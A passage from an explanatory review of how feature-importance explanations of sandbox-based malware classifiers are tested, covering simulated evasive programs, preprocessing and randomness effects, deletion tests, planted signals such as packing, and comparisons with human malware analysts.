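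None of the rankings shown in the paper belongs to the random forest. For each set and each recording method, the team showed the top ten calls of the classifier that flagged the most simulated samples:

| Set | Cuckoo ranking | Kernel ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Java | Gradient boosting | Decision tree |
| Clock | Nearest neighbours | Gradient boosting |
| Sleep | AdaBoost | Decision tree |
| Windows encryption | Linear support vector machine | Gradient boosting |

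The experiment doesn't test a forest's Gini ranking directly, because the forest classifies the samples but the explanations come from other models, which often classified the same samples differently. The nearest-neighbours ranking is based on how well each call works alone, not on Gini importance, and the support vector machine's ranking uses its weights.

The choice of behaviour and system also limits the conclusions. Waiting is only one kind of evasion, and the experiment did not test calls that check for a debugger or a virtual machine, which were central to the 2019 interpretation. Windows XP was already obsolete, and most of the ransomware is now at least ten years old. Small changes in how a program does the same job can probably still greatly alter the verdict on newer systems, but the particular calls and thresholds may differ.

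### The same test in the thesis

The thesis describes earlier versions of three of the four experiments, with equally large training sets and the same range of waits. Its forests were 96.8% accurate on real programs with Cuckoo data and 97.7% with kernel data, about the same as in the later paper. On the simulated programs, however, the results were very different:

| Set and recording | Flagged in the thesis | Flagged in the 2022 paper |
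|---|---|---|
| Java, Cuckoo | 35.0% | 62.9% |
| Java, kernel | 48.6% | 58.1% |
| Clock, Cuckoo | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| Clock, kernel | 48.6% | 73.6% |
| Sleep, Cuckoo | 8.1% | 31.2% |
| Sleep, kernel | 3.1% | 40.0% |

The waiting-time patterns changed too. In the thesis, a decision tree trained on Cuckoo data flagged all Java samples with waits above two seconds. One trained on kernel data flagged nearly all the samples with shorter waits and few with longer ones. Nunes took this as evidence that user-level detectors respond to evasion and kernel-level ones to activity. In the later paper, the Cuckoo decision tree instead flagged fewer samples as the waits grew, and the kernel decision tree flagged 97.4% of the whole set.

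The cause of these differences is unclear, but it may be preprocessing. In the thesis, Nunes divided each count by the run's total, so every row contained shares of calls. A drop in file calls then raises the share of every other call, even if the program makes no more of them. The two sets of detectors had nearly the same accuracy on real programs but responded differently to the same kind of change, so the conclusion about evasion depends on details that ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal.

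Chance also had a large effect. Across 1,000 forests trained on the same Cuckoo data, the average rate for the Java set was 35.0%, but the most common result was 0.07%, and hardly any of the forests had a rate near the average. Many of the samples are nearly alike, so a small difference between two forests can change how hundreds of them are classified.

Changing one setting of the forest mattered just as much. When the forest considered all the columns at each split, instead of a random subset, its rate on the Java set rose from 35.0% to 75.0% with Cuckoo data and from 48.6% to 67.0% with kernel data. The setting affects which calls a forest uses, and this difference showed in the results on the simulated programs, while the results on real programs stayed the same.

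Nunes also removed two timing calls, NtYieldExecution and NtQueryPerformanceCounter, from the kernel data and retrained the classifiers. The share of the Java set flagged by gradient boosting rose from 0.54% to 67.1%, while the share flagged by the forest rose only from 48.6% to 51.0%. In gradient boosting's Gini ranking, NtYieldExecution was eighth and NtQueryPerformanceCounter wasn't in the top ten. So calls well below the top of a ranking can determine how a classifier labels programs that make them unusually often, as the Java samples did.

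The jump to 67.1% is less impressive than it looks, because about two thirds of the samples waited a second or less, and a single changed verdict on that group of similar samples would produce it. Gradient boosting's rate rose to 67.0% when it was allowed to grow deeper trees, with no calls removed.

Adding calls had a similar effect. When Nunes included the user-interface calls he had left out of the Cuckoo data, DrawTextExA and FindWindowA became the top two calls in the forest's Gini ranking. Accuracy on real programs barely changed, from 96.8% to 97.0%, but on the Java set the forest's rate rose from 35.0% to 60.0% and the decision tree's fell from 76.7% to 35.4%. The two calls had evidently replaced others that carried much the same information about the training programs, and the change mattered only for programs of a different kind.

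### Deletion tests

Changing a program's row of feature values is much easier than changing the program itself. A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes two versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

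It isn't obvious what it means to remove a call count. Setting it to zero means that the program never made the call, which can itself be evidence. In the ten-run tree that starts with WriteProcessMemory, B1 is still classified as benign when its NtDelayExecution count is set to zero. The deletion test would therefore suggest that sleeping doesn't matter, although a second call would change the classification to malware. Setting all three of B1's counts to zero also changes it to malware, although a program that makes no calls can do no harm. Replacing the counts with values from real runs avoids the special meaning of zero but, like shuffling, creates unrealistic rows.

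A deletion test also needs a comparison, because removing any features may change the output. *NLLog* (2026), a system that rewrites computer logs as sentences and searches them for anomalies, compares the sentences with the highest Shapley values to random and lowest-ranked ones. On logs from a supercomputer, removing the top-ranked sentences reduced the predicted probability of an anomaly by 0.547 on average. In a test that added sentences instead, the single top-ranked sentence had an effect 0.029 larger than a random one on the supercomputer logs and 0.072 larger on logs from a distributed file system. Both differences were clearly above zero, so the explanations identified sentences that the detector used, though a single sentence made little difference.

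The supercomputer deletion result covers only anomalies that the detector had caught, because the others started with a probability near zero that could not fall much further. A test for malware should also include false alarms, since an analyst needs the explanation most when the verdict may be wrong. As with shuffling, the test should remove overlapping calls as a group.

### Planted signals

Researchers can also control what a detector can learn, and then check whether the explanation reflects it. The copied columns of Mohseni and colleagues are a simple case, because a copy adds no information. Besides copying 20 columns, they added up to 100 copies per group of features and measured how much credit the original columns lost. The effect differed between two equally accurate gradient-boosting programs. With LightGBM, the average loss was 44.6% and varied little. With XGBoost, it was 37.9%,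 but the original columns lost over 80% in some groups and gained credit in others. These programs detected malicious files, not malicious behaviour, but correlated call counts should cause the same problem.

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, controlled an existing signal, packing, which compresses or encrypts a program file. Malware authors often use packing, but so do ordinary developers. The researchers built six training sets, each with 4,396 packed malware files and 4,396 benign files. In the first set, none of the benign files were packed, so signs of packing separated the classes perfectly. The share of packed benign files rose step by step until every file in the last set was packed, and packing alone couldn't distinguish the classes.

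They trained a neural network on each set and used TRUSTEE, a tool that fits a small decision tree to a model's predictions, to find the network's most important features. After inspecting the files byte by byte, they judged that 85 to 90% of these features were traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text rather than malicious behaviour. Such artefacts still made up most of the important features when packing could no longer separate the classes, apparently because the network relied on other incidental differences between the two collections of files.

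This design would work well for sandbox recordings. One could install a harmless background program for all the malware runs and none of the benign ones, then gradually make it equally common in both, and check whether its calls start high in the Gini ranking and fall as the runs become balanced. If they didn't, the ranking would have failed to reveal a known artefact, unless accuracy on balanced runs showed that the forest had ignored it. Mohammed and Zhang's percentages are harder to apply here, because they concern static features and depend on manual judgements about what counts as malicious behaviour.

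### Comparison with human analysts

One can also check, without changing the program, whether a detector uses the same evidence as professional malware analysts. Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* with an online game, in which 72 novices and 38 experts classified 20 files from sandbox reports. The reports started out blank, and players could reveal 15 kinds of information, such as network traffic, registry changes or the text contained in the file. They lost a point for each one, so they had a reason to choose only what they found most useful.

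Experts and novices preferred roughly the same information, mostly about what the program did when it ran. Two machine-learning models trained on 21,944 reports often relied on static properties of the file. Their highest-ranked features were entries in the file's resource section, where Windows programs store icons, menus and dialogs. The human players ranked this information last and almost never used it.

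The models performed like an average expert when they had all the information. When Aonzo and colleagues gave them only what experts had chosen to see for each file, the models did worse than random guessing. This is a sufficiency test with evidence chosen by people, and it shows that the models depended on something else. But it probably exaggerates the difference, because the models had learned from full reports and were then tested on rows with most of the information missing. Retraining them on only the experts' preferred information would show whether they could have used it.

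An explanation can be correct even when it differs from the one an analyst would give. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines a faithful explanation as one that describes what the model does, rather than what a person would do with the same input. If a model relies on icons and menus, an explanation that ranks them first is correct, and one that lists suspicious network traffic because analysts expect it is misleading. Comparing explanations with analysts' judgments is still useful for deciding what to test next. When a detector relies heavily on a feature that experts ignore, the feature may be a clue they overlooked or a quirk of the sample collection. Running the detector on programs from another source can help tell which.
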